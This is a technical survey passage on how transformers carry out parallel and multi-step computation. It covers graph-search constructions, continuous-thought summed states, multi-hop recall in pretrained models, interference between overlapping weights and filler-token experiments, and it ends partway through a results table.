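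The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although preliminary checks on other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different registers. The prompts also use one token for a node at the start of an edge and another for the same node at the end of an edge, which makes matching easier than in ordinary text.

### Whether training finds parallel solutions

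Sanford and colleagues trained models that use doubling, but did not explain why gradient descent finds such solutions. The strongest proofs so far about what gradient descent learns are for models that write out their steps. Ma and Sojoudi analyse depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back a step. Their two-layer model outputs each move as a token, so the number of layers does not limit the length of the search. They prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, can train this model on relabelled copies of a single small graph and have it make valid moves on every directed graph with a given number of nodes.

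In Ma and Sojoudi's proof, the model learns much less through training than the result suggests. They set the first layer by hand and fix part of the second, so training only adjusts which tokens the second layer's two heads attend to, starting from specially chosen values. Their experiments with 16 nodes confirmed the predicted rates, but the hardest cases took about 500 times as long to learn as the rest.

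For deeper models, they prove only that suitable weights exist. A model with k ≥ 3 layers can check before each move whether a neighbour leads to the target within a total of 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten. The growth again comes from doubling across the positions that hold the edges. The gradient-flow proof does not extend to these models, so it doesn't show that training would produce the doubling.

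*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has the same limit. It uses the tree task of Brinkmann and colleagues but lets the model write out the path from goal to root before the path from root to goal. This long output replaces both the depth and the parallel search, so one layer with two heads suffices, and gradient descent provably learns the solution. One head finds the next node, and the other tracks whether the model is moving up to the root or back down to the goal.

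Ye and colleagues come closer to proving parallel computation in a single pass. They split the weights of their simplified model into two parts. One part passes information only between nodes whose known surroundings overlap, as the tripling method requires. The other adds up information from the whole graph and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many links. This shortcut works for most random graphs but fails on graphs such as two separate groups in which each node is linked to every other node in its own group.

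The training data determine which part dominates. Disconnected graphs weaken the shortcut, because it predicts connections that don't exist. Connected graphs with paths longer than 3^L links strengthen it, because the other part can't detect connections over that distance. Ye and colleagues prove that if the weakening effect is larger, training can converge only to solutions without the shortcut. The proof assumes nonnegative weights that already have this two-part form.

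Ye and colleagues found results consistent with this account when they trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes. The models were nearly perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but they almost never got a graph entirely right if it consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes. Two layers can handle these chains, because their paths have at most nine links. When the researchers removed all training graphs with paths longer than nine links, the same architecture succeeded on the chains.

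But training data can also be too easy. A one-layer version of the simplified model can handle paths of up to three links, but when trained only on graphs with paths of up to two, it failed to generalise to longer chains. It did best when the longest paths in the training graphs had three links, the most it can handle.

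## Several search states summed in one vector

In Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-search model, each branch of the search ran at its own position, and two branches shared a vector only when they merged. A model can also keep every branch in one vector from the start by summing the vectors of all the nodes it has reached. Such summed states appear in models that reason with continuous thoughts instead of written words.

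### Thoughts without tokens

When a language model writes out its reasoning, at each step it uses the last layer's vector to score every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, and takes that token's embedding as the next input. If a search could continue from node a or node b, the model has to write one of them. It can still attend to the earlier layers at positions it has already processed, but the new position starts from only the chosen node.

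Continuous thought avoids this choice, because the last layer's vector becomes the next input and can give weight to both a and b. Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 under the name Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". After a set number of thoughts, an answer marker in the input switches the model back to ordinary output. Each thought takes a full pass through the layers, so ten thoughts in a two-layer model allow 20 layers of sequential computation. Ten written tokens would allow just as many, but a vector can carry more information to the next step than a single token can.

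### A search in two layers

Zhu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to run a breadth-first search in this way. Breadth-first search visits all nodes one edge from the root, then all nodes two edges away, and so on. Their prompt lists each edge as three tokens: the source node, the target node and a marker that closes the edge. It then gives two candidate destinations, exactly one of which is reachable, followed by the root.

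Every vector has a content part for the token itself, two buffers for copied tokens, and a part for the position. The root's embedding serves as the starting thought, and each step works as follows:

1. In layer 1, each edge marker copies the edge's source into its first buffer and the target into its second. The heads find these tokens by counting back one or two positions.
2. In layer 2, the current thought compares its content with the first buffer of every edge marker. The score is positive if the thought contains the edge's source and zero if it doesn't. With large enough weights, softmax divides nearly all the attention equally among the edges that leave a reached node, and the head adds their targets to the thought.
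3. The MLP reads off the weight of each node in the result. It sets weights below a small threshold to 0 and all others to 1, and normalisation then scales the vector to length 1.

The threshold removes the noise that softmax leaves, since softmax never gives an edge exactly zero attention. It also evens out the nodes' weights, because a node with two incoming edges would otherwise get double the weight.

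The nodes reached earlier stay in the sum because the residual connection carries the old thought forward. In *Emergence of Frontier Superposition*, Gu and Fu (2026) trained a related model with and without this connection. Removing it lowered the cosine similarity between the first summed state and the ideal equal-weight sum from 0.91 to 0.27.

### Two steps by hand

An example graph has the edges r→a, r→b, a→c and b→d, plus a sixth node x with no edges. The root is r, and the candidates are d and x. The table tracks each node's weight, ignoring the small amount of stray attention.

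| | r | a | b | c | d | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1, after attention | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First thought | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2, after attention | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Second thought | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Answer | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

In step 1, the thought contains only r, so the two edges leaving r each get half the attention. Normalisation has already scaled the targets stored at the edge markers to 1/√3, so a and b enter with a weight of 0.29. After thresholding, the first thought is (r + a + b)/√3. In step 2, the sources of all four edges have been reached, so each edge gets a quarter of the attention. After thresholding, the second thought is (r + a + b + c + d)/√5. A third thought would be the same vector because no new nodes can be reached,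 so extra thoughts don't change the result.

To answer, the model adds two signals at the answer marker. Layer 1 copies the last thought there, and layer 2 fetches the two candidates from the prompt. The MLP thresholds the two signals separately, so d counts once as a reached node and once as a candidate. Every other node, including x, counts only once, so the model outputs d.

The proof sets the threshold at 1/(4n) for a graph of n nodes, or about 0.04 here. This is too high for some dense graphs. If 1,000 edges leave the reached nodes of a 100-node graph, a new node with one incoming edge gets a weight of about 0.0006. This is below the threshold of 0.0025, so the search misses the node. The argument works if the threshold depends on the number of edges and attention is made sharper to keep the noise below it.

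The second thought doesn't record how the search reached each node. The edges r→a, r→b, a→d and b→c would have produced the same vector. A summed state therefore holds the current results of several chains without showing which results belong to which chain, whereas the registers of Brinkmann and colleagues hold whole subpaths. Each step also applies the same operation, following an edge, to everything in the sum, so the construction can't do one kind of computation on the branch at a and another on the branch at b.

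### What the theorem compares

The theorem fixes a maximum prompt length and a maximum number of nodes. It then gives a single set of weights that finds the reachable candidate in every directed graph within those limits, provided that the number of thoughts is at least the graph's diameter D. (The diameter is the largest number of edges on any shortest path between two nodes.)

For constant-depth models that sample tokens, the best known result Zhu and colleagues cite uses on the order of n² steps. They do not prove that fewer steps are impossible and list such a lower bound as future work. Gu and Fu call n² a lower bound, which overstates what Zhu and colleagues claim.

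The n² figure may also be the wrong comparison. Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer model writes out a depth-first search, which enters and leaves each node at most once and so takes fewer than 2n moves. Its width has to grow with the number of nodes, as does the width in the continuous-thought construction. Continuous thought reduces these roughly 2n steps to D. In a balanced binary tree with 1,023 nodes, searching from the root takes nine thoughts instead of up to about 2,000 written moves. In a single chain the advantage disappears because each thought extends the search by only one edge, and doubling across positions can be much faster.

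### Why this is not feature superposition

Because the proof assumes orthonormal token embeddings, the content part and the two buffers each need at least one coordinate per token, and the width must exceed three times the vocabulary size. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require more than 150,000 coordinates. The MLPs also grow with the vocabulary, with three neurons per token in the first layer and two in the second.

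The construction has enough dimensions and neurons for every node to have its own, so it uses neither feature superposition nor computation in superposition. Gu and Fu likewise call the summed state "mathematically distinct" from feature superposition, despite the shared name.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a real model could pack the three parts into fewer dimensions with nearly orthogonal directions, but they don't calculate the interference. It can be estimated as roughly √(k/d) for k active features in d dimensions. With 20 reached nodes in a vector of 768 coordinates, the typical interference would be about 0.16 of a node's own signal. With 300 reached nodes it would be about 0.62, and a threshold would no longer reliably separate reached nodes from unreached ones. A breadth-first search can reach more nodes at every step, so a model can combine summed search states with nearly orthogonal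 directions in one vector only while the search is small.

A pretrained language model can't satisfy the orthogonality assumption at all, because its vocabulary is much larger than its width.

### What a trained model does

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model of width 768 from scratch on reachability questions that take three or four steps to solve. The graphs averaged about 23 nodes and 36 edges. At stage i of training, the model produced i continuous thoughts and then had to predict the i-th node on a given solution path. The thoughts had no training targets of their own.

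The trained model answered nearly all of the 419 test questions correctly, while guessing would get 50%. A two-layer model that wrote out the path solved about 75%, no more than a model that answered immediately. A 12-layer model that wrote out the path solved 83%.

The comparison somewhat favours continuous thought because the written solutions in the training data contained only correct paths. A model trained on them never learns to backtrack, so it has to pick the right branch at every node. A harder test would compare continuous thought with a model trained on written searches that include backtracking, as in Ma and Sojoudi's work.

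In the model's first layer, the edge markers attended almost entirely to their own source and target, as in the construction. In layer 2, the attention from each new thought depended on how far the search had come. The table gives the average attention per edge, summed over all heads. Each group after the first includes the groups listed below it.

| Edge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
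| Source not yet reached | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Source reached | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Source reached in the latest step | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the solution path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

Edges with a reached source got about 50 times as much attention as the rest in the first step, but only about 2.4 times as much in the fourth. From the second step on, the standard deviation of attention across edges with a reached source was larger than the mean. The edges on the solution path, however, kept most of their weight.

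The thoughts narrow in the same way. In the fourth thought, the dot product with a node on the solution path averaged about 9.5 in one run, compared with 2.3 for all nodes reached in the latest step and 0.6 for all reached nodes. Two further runs gave similar numbers. The trained state is therefore a weighted sum that puts more and more weight on one path, whereas the construction gives all nodes equal weight.

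Training on the solution path doesn't seem to fully explain this preference. In a second experiment, the target at each stage was a random node from the latest step of the search. That model was also nearly perfect and distributed its weights similarly. Zhu and colleagues leave the reason open.

All these measurements are correlational. A direct test would subtract one node's vector from a thought and check whether that node's successors disappear from the next thought.

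### Why training on one path produces a sum

The model learns to follow several branches at once, even though its training data contain only one correct path per question. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The paper takes the copying in layer 1 as given and reduces layer 2 to a single number, μ, which measures how strongly a thought picks up the target of an edge whose source it contains. If μ is zero, the model doesn't search at all, and if μ is very large, nodes with many incoming edges crowd out the others.

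Each node has some number of incoming edges from reached nodes. Gradient descent changes μ in proportion to the difference between this number for the correct next node and its average over all nodes, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Raising μ shifts probability towards nodes with many of these edges, which raises the average until the two quantities are equal.

Suppose the edges are r→a, r→b, a→c, b→c and b→d, node x is again unconnected, and the correct path is r→b→d. At the second step, d has one incoming edge and c has two. The equation balances at μ ≈ 0.89, where c gets a probability of about 21% and d about 13%. If μ kept growing, c would end up with all the probability, and the loss would be high because d is the correct node. With only this local information, the model does best by keeping both c and d.

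The theorem does not apply if the correct node has the most incoming edges of all, because μ then grows without limit. The same happens if the loss rewards the model for any reachable node, since the model can then concentrate on c without increasing the loss. The proof covers relabelled copies of one graph at a time, whereas real training data mix many graphs.

In experiments on a two-layer model with 96.2% final accuracy, the corresponding attention gap between edges at the frontier of the search and all other edges levelled off around 60 in the first training stage. As predicted, the gap grew well past this value under a loss that accepts any reachable node. This is stronger evidence than the plateau alone, which could occur because softmax with such a gap already sends nearly all attention to the frontier and leaves little gradient. After the second stage, the model also searched correctly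 in its third and fourth thoughts, which it had not yet trained on.

The simplified model uses linear attention, so a large μ gives new nodes more weight in the sum. The two-layer construction uses softmax attention, where the weights add up to one, and it relies on very sharp attention to spread weight evenly over the right edges. The argument about μ explains why keeping several branches is useful, but it would need changes to apply to the attention scores of a real transformer.

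When the sum is uneven, a reached node with a large weight could score higher than the correct candidate, unless the bonus for being a candidate is large enough. Zhu and colleagues prove that training sets the two signals in a suitable ratio, which also works on new graphs if their sums are no more uneven than those in the training data.

Gu and Fu examine which training signals are sufficient. Their model has one layer per search step instead of repeated thoughts, and their graphs are random and sparse. In a three-step model, the last state reached a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the ideal sum when the loss compared the state after every step with that ideal, and about 0.36 when the loss covered only the last state. Their formula predicts both values to within 0.02, although the paper is inconsistent about which numbers are predictions and which are measurements.

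They conclude that feedback on the final state alone provably fails, because the gradient shrinks at every layer on the way back. This is plausible for deep models. With four successors per node and ten steps, the first layer's gradient would be 256 times smaller. In the three-step model, however, the same formula only halves it, so other causes may have contributed to the poor result there.

The experiment shows less about spontaneous emergence than its title suggests, because the successful losses use the summed state, or the set of nodes in it, as the training target. Even then, a similarity of 0.7 means that only about half of the vector's squared length lies in the ideal direction. Coconut's stages fall between these cases, because they give separate feedback on each step but use only one node as the target.

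### Collapse in pretrained models

The models discussed so far were trained only on graph search. *The Illusion of Superposition* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) looks for summed states in language models pretrained on ordinary text.

The simplest method, Soft Thinking, needs no extra training. Each next input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied it to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 500 mathematics problems. At regular intervals, they replaced one soft token with the most probable token and compared the model's internal vectors with and without the replacement. The vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, and the predictions decoded from the middle layers were also nearly identical.

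This result reflects the soft tokens more than the model's capacity for superposition. The mixture weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, equivalent to one token having about 95% of the weight and a single alternative having the rest, so there was little to collapse. When the weight was spread more evenly, it was often split between punctuation marks or prepositions rather than lines of reasoning.

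Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore also tested equal-weight mixtures of random tokens, using the smaller model Pythia-1B. In the last layers, the model's predictions still became sharply concentrated, and this tendency grew during pretraining. They infer that training on next-token prediction causes a model to settle on one token.

The inference is reasonable for the output, which is what a continuous thought feeds back. It is less convincing for the intermediate layers, since a model can prepare one confident prediction while carrying other information forward. The comparison with a randomly initialised network, whose predictions stayed spread out, adds little support, because an untrained network has no basis for confident predictions on any input. The test also used a sum of random words as input, which no search would produce.

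In the second test, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used Coconut to fine-tune GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The task was again reachability, now posed as sentences about invented categories. The fine-tuned models scored between 93.3% and 100%. The researchers then removed the continuous thoughts and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0 percentage point, and for GPT-2 it stayed at 99.0%.

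The thoughts contained no visible search either. The final answer had the largest weight among the entities in the question from the start, whereas in a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next step had the largest weight until the answer overtook it at the end. The fine-tuned models apparently found the answer while reading the question and then copied it from thought to thought. How they found it is unknown. They may have worked in parallel across the positions of the prompt, since a dozen layers are more than enough for chains of this length, but a statistical shortcut would give the same result in this test.

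Models trained from scratch behaved differently. In a two-layer model, the intermediate thoughts gave most weight to the correct next node and a substantial share to its wrong neighbours. Removing the thoughts lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. A model that lost only its search results could still guess between the two candidates and be right about half the time, so the drop to 13.8% suggests that removing the thoughts also disrupted how the model answers. The size of the effect also varies between runs, as three runs of a model of the same size averaged 30.9% without thoughts.

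These results agree with those of Zhu and colleagues, who also trained from scratch. They do not show that pretraining caused the collapse, because the models trained from scratch also used a vocabulary of 40 symbols instead of English sentences, and a version of Coconut that trains for one node per stage and never shows the full written solution. Either difference might matter. A small model that first learned to write out its steps, and only then trained with continuous thoughts, still represented several neighbours at once. So next-token training on the task itself is not enough to prevent summed states.

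### Width and depth

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also varied the shape of the models they trained from scratch while keeping the number of parameters at about 15 million. The accuracies are averages over three runs.

| Layers | Width | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% | 39.7% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% | 73.2% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% | 70.0% |

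The deep, narrow models did worse, and the thoughts hardly helped the 12-layer model. It scored 72.4%, about the same as a two-layer model that answers without intermediate steps, so it seems not to have learned the search.

This comparison alone can't separate the effect of less width from that of more depth. But at a constant width of 768, a 12-layer model still reached 91.2%, so more depth by itself does limited harm. The reverse test supports the same conclusion. No model with a width of 64 or less scored above 68.3%, even with 12 layers, and removing the thoughts lowered scores by at most about three points.

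This pattern fits the construction, which needs three orthogonal copies of the vocabulary. For 40 symbols that takes 120 coordinates, which fit well within a width of 768 but not a width of 64. The successful two-layer models therefore had no need for feature superposition. The failure of the narrow models may mean that training doesn't readily combine summed states with overlapping node vectors. This evidence is only suggestive, because narrow models also have fewer parameters and smaller attention heads. With eight heads and a width of 64, each head has to match nodes using only eight coordinates. The 12-layer model of width 320 also failed, even though it had room for 120 orthogonal coordinates, so vector capacity can't be the only obstacle.

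### Several paths or one path compressed

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) claims that pretrained models can learn to follow several reasoning paths at once with the right training. It agrees that Soft Thinking can't achieve this, and attributes Coconut's weaknesses to the last-layer vectors that Coconut feeds back as input. In a pretrained model, these vectors have quite different statistics from token embeddings, so the early layers receive inputs unlike any they have learned to process.

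The Latent-SFT method cuts written solutions into segments and trains an encoder to summarise the reasoning up to the end of each segment. Each summary is a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the sum of token embeddings weighted by that distribution becomes the latent token. Further training ensures that the rest of the solution can be reconstructed from these latent tokens. Finally, the language model learns to produce the distributions by itself, with random noise added to the targets so that it doesn't memorise them.

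Deng and colleagues report better accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on six mathematics benchmarks, with reasoning chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. They interpret the latent tokens as a superposition of several reasoning paths and reject the view that each token compresses only one.

Shorter chains are consistent with both interpretations. A latent token built from the segment "3 × 4 = 12" might give equal weight to 3, 4 and 12. Its entropy would be that of three equally likely tokens, even though all three belong to the same step of one solution. Any count of parallel paths based on how widely the weights are spread would have to exclude such cases. The training procedure makes them likely because each latent token summarises one written solution and isn't required to represent an alternative.

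The distinction is easier to draw in graph search, because a and b are different branches by definition. In a mathematics problem, one would have to identify steps that exclude each other, such as two different first moves, and find both in the same latent token. Removing one should then weaken the later steps that depend on it and leave the other line of reasoning intact. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not test Latent-SFT, so their finding of collapse neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

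## Evidence from pretrained language models

The graph-search models learned from data that rewarded search. Ordinary language models learn to predict text, so any parallel traces in them would have to be a by-product. When such a model answers a question immediately, its intermediate results exist only in its activations. As with the toy networks, decoding a result shows only that it is present, and showing that the model uses it requires an intervention. Evidence of a parallel trace must show that the model uses more than one line of intermediate results during the same pass, either in one vector or at different token positions.

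### Questions with several hops

Answering "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" takes two steps, or hops. The model has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. Stevie Wonder is called the bridge entity, and his name appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Researchers often look for bridge entities with a method called Patchscopes. It copies a vector from the question into a placeholder in a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions. The model continues this prompt by describing whatever the vector represents. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes in 2024 to trace two-hop questions through the layers. Early layers identified the bridge entity, and later layers used it to find the answer.

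Biran and colleagues also copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue from there. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026), this corrected up to 66% of the previously wrong answers. The first hop had often finished too late, leaving too few layers for the second. This is causal evidence for a single chain that runs upwards through the layers, but not for parallel traces, because the second hop has to wait for the first.

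Sohee Yang and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second hop. Conversely, a model can answer correctly without the bridge entity if it has learned a direct association between the subject of the question and the answer. Pan and colleagues report that removing such shortcuts reduced accuracy by nearly a factor of three.

*Distributional Reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) reports that a model's middle layers represent several possible bridge entities, or intermediate answers, at once. A linear map from these candidates to the possible final answers predicted much of the model's output. For example, when a model is asked for the first letter of a fruit's colour, "yellow" and "green" might both be active in the middle layers, followed by "Y" and "G" in the output.

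This resembles the summed search state, with several candidates in one vector and the same operation applied to each. But the evidence is statistical, and the same pattern could arise because the model is unsure about the colour or because related words tend to become active together. To show that each candidate leads to its own answer, researchers would have to remove "green" from the vector and check that "G" becomes less likely while "Y" doesn't.

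### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model resolves one hop per group of layers, each bridge entity should become decodable before the entities that depend on it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tested this prediction with Patchscopes on GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. It used questions with two to four hops and first analysed those where the model answered the full question and each individual hop correctly.

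The table shows the average layer at which an entity first became decodable. The subject is the entity the question starts from, and the last token is where the model produces its answer.

| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
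| Llama 3 | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two hops, both models follow the expected order. With four hops, the final answer appears in Llama 3 before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and conclude that it grows stronger as the number of hops increases. The averages support this for Llama 3 but not clearly for GPT-J, which had only 42 suitable four-hop questions. At the last token alone, the order on four-hop questions is fully reversed in both models, with the final answer first and the first bridge entity last.

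The inversion matters because information only moves up through the layers. An answer present in layer 4 can't depend on a bridge entity that the model first computes in layer 6. Either the model reached the early answer by another route, or the bridge was present earlier in a form that Patchscopes couldn't decode. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, so Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis with two filters and found the same inversion for Llama 3 on four-hop questions. The averages also pool many questions, and the bridge and the answer may have been decodable in different ones. Counts for individual questions still showed more inversions with more hops.

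Liu and colleagues attribute the early answers to direct recall from context. By the last token, the model has processed the whole question and may associate it with an answer before the chain is complete. Deeper attention layers then select from everything the model has recalled.

They tested whether the early signal affects the answer by replacing individual activations with ones from a run with noise added to the subject. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than disturbing the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, disturbing those layers had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject. GPT-J, the weaker model, therefore seems to rely more on early associations.

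Liu and colleagues describe this as "a superposition of probabilistic reasoning paths". Their experiments suggest that a chain starting at the subject position and an association at the last token can both contribute to one answer. The experiments don't show that one vector carries several chains, because a decoding rate of 30% for an entity could mean that it was clearly present for 30% of the questions and absent for the rest.

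### Two ways to add at once

Addition is a clearer example of two computations running in parallel. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum as roughly 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Neither path alone gives the answer, but together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

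The two paths compute different things from the same inputs, and both operate at the position of the equals sign before they merge. They are therefore a better example of several traces in one vector than a spread of candidate answers is. But the paths are short, and it isn't clear whether their directions overlap. A vector with thousands of coordinates could hold the approximate sum and the last digit in separate subspaces, and the model would then not need feature superposition to run both paths.

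Lindsey and colleagues found the paths with an attribution graph, which traces how features affect one another on a particular prompt. The method replaces the model's MLPs with a network of sparser, more interpretable features. The graph therefore describes this replacement, and researchers have to check what it shows by intervening on the original model. The graph includes whatever the replacement fails to reproduce as unexplained error. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

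The method also takes attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head copied a particular digit to the equals sign. Jermyn and colleagues consider this the main unsolved problem in understanding attention. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the interesting computation may be the choice of which option to attend to. They also note that graphs based on MLP features alone add up all the routes through the attention heads, so they don't show where attention contributed. Such a graph could therefore omit a second trace that differed only in its route through attention.

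### Interference in the weights

If computations share a vector, they should sometimes interfere with one another. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for this interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model was trained on ordinary text and code but is small enough to measure individual connections.

The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its vectors have only 256 coordinates, so the tokens' directions must overlap. Turner and colleagues calculated how strongly each token, position or feature directly affects every other feature and possible output. They call these effects virtual weights. For example, the virtual weight from one token to the next is the dot product of the first token's input vector with the second token's output vector. The model behaves as if it stored these numbers separately,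 although it doesn't.

The clearest case of interference involves the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model must predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" is to the output "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. If training could adjust each virtual weight independently, there would be no reason for this one to be large.

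The error does little damage because other signals outweigh it. The model adds up three contributions to its prediction: one directly from the current token, one from attention and one from the MLP. In this example, each contribution gives its highest score to a different wrong token, but all three give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total. One vector therefore combines several contributions, but they are parts of a single prediction, not separate multi-step traces.

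To measure how common interference is, Turner and colleagues estimated how much each virtual weight changes the output. For a sample of weights, they also estimated whether removing the weight would raise or lower the loss. The model has about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times its number of parameters. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Most of the remaining weights with large effects were helpful. The most effective helpful weight of each type had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

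Nearly half of the sampled weights helped on average, which suggests that there are far more helpful virtual weights than parameters. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's counting bound, because the same 2.9 million parameters determine all the virtual weights, which therefore can't be chosen independently. Turner and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of the virtual weights account for 90% of the total benefit.

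These measurements show that a trained language model tolerates interference between overlapping connections. Because the model has only one layer, they can't show whether such errors build up over a longer computation. The evidence from a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is weaker. Many of its virtual weights connected features that were never active together in millions of tokens, and Anthropic's researchers had earlier suggested that these weights were interference too.

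### Computations spread across attention heads

Jermyn and colleagues looked for similar sharing in attention. They trained a network to reproduce an attention layer of an 18-layer model using 100,000 features, each of which could use its own mixture of the layer's heads. They then trained a version that limited each feature to a single head. To reach the same accuracy, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features were harder to interpret.

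Features can also extend across layers. One set of features trained on the attention values of layers 4 and 10 together needed only about half as many active features as two separate sets with the same error. This fits the earlier suggestion that one step of a computation may be spread across several layers.

However, a computation can be spread over many heads without sharing them with other computations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that perform more computations than the number of heads they use, so six heads that jointly perform one computation wouldn't qualify.

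Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. It favours decompositions in which few parts matter on any given input and the rest can be partly or fully removed, in any combination, without changing the output. About 10,000 parts remained in use across 24 matrices, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each position.

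In the second layer, the parts that determine attention spanned several heads. One query part and one key part together directed attention to recent tokens. Removing that query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query parts had little effect. Removing the pair's contribution also eliminated this behaviour in every head that had shown it clearly. These results are causal evidence for one computation distributed over several heads.

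The evidence that separate computations share a part is weaker. Some parts seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming vector pointed along the part's direction or against it. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as their method failing to separate the two, and they illustrate how this can happen with a toy network that runs 64 small circuits, one at a time, in layers of width 21. In its decomposition, circuits that share a source or target can merge into a single part without loss of accuracy. A shared part may therefore reflect real sharing in the network, or it may only mean that the method stopped too early.

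The number of parts doesn't settle the question either. Each matrix uses about 415 parts on average, fewer than the 768 independent directions it could hold. But individual matrices may use more than 768, and parts may overlap even where there is room for them not to. The decomposition is also imperfect. When the researchers searched harder for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant parts to remove, removing them changed the output drastically.

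### When filler tokens help

If interference limits how much one vector can carry, a model could use more vectors. Researchers test this by adding filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question and says nothing about the solution, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute without adding layers. (The theory of padding studies what such positions can add in principle.)

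In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the written reasoning of commercial language models with dots and found no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small transformers can learn to use the dots. In one task, the models had to decide whether any three items in a list sum to zero, which a model can check by examining many combinations separately. They learned to do this with dots only if their training data also included written reasoning that broke the problem into parallel parts. Reasoning in which each step depended on the previous one did not teach them to use the dots.

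A transformer can spread a parallel computation over blank positions, but it doesn't easily learn to do so. Larger models now seem to do it without special training. Brauer and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt's finding that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%.

Brauer and colleagues tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on four kinds of task. In "1-fact addition", the model adds a given number to a recalled one, such as the age at which Mozart died. In "2-fact addition", it adds two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In the letter task, it finds, for example, the last letter of an Indian state's capital. In the equation task, it works out a chain of values from the prompt without recalling any facts.

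Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. They gave the models ten solved examples and used the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table shows selected results from both studies.

| Model | Task | Without filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
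| DeepSeek V3 | 1-fact addition | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2-fact addition | 21.1% | 24.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 2-fact addition | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Letter | 61% | 70% |
| Kimi K2 | Letter | 69% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |
| Kimi K2 | Equations | 18.4% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Arithmetic | 51.0% | 61.7% |
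| DeepSeek V3.2 | Arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
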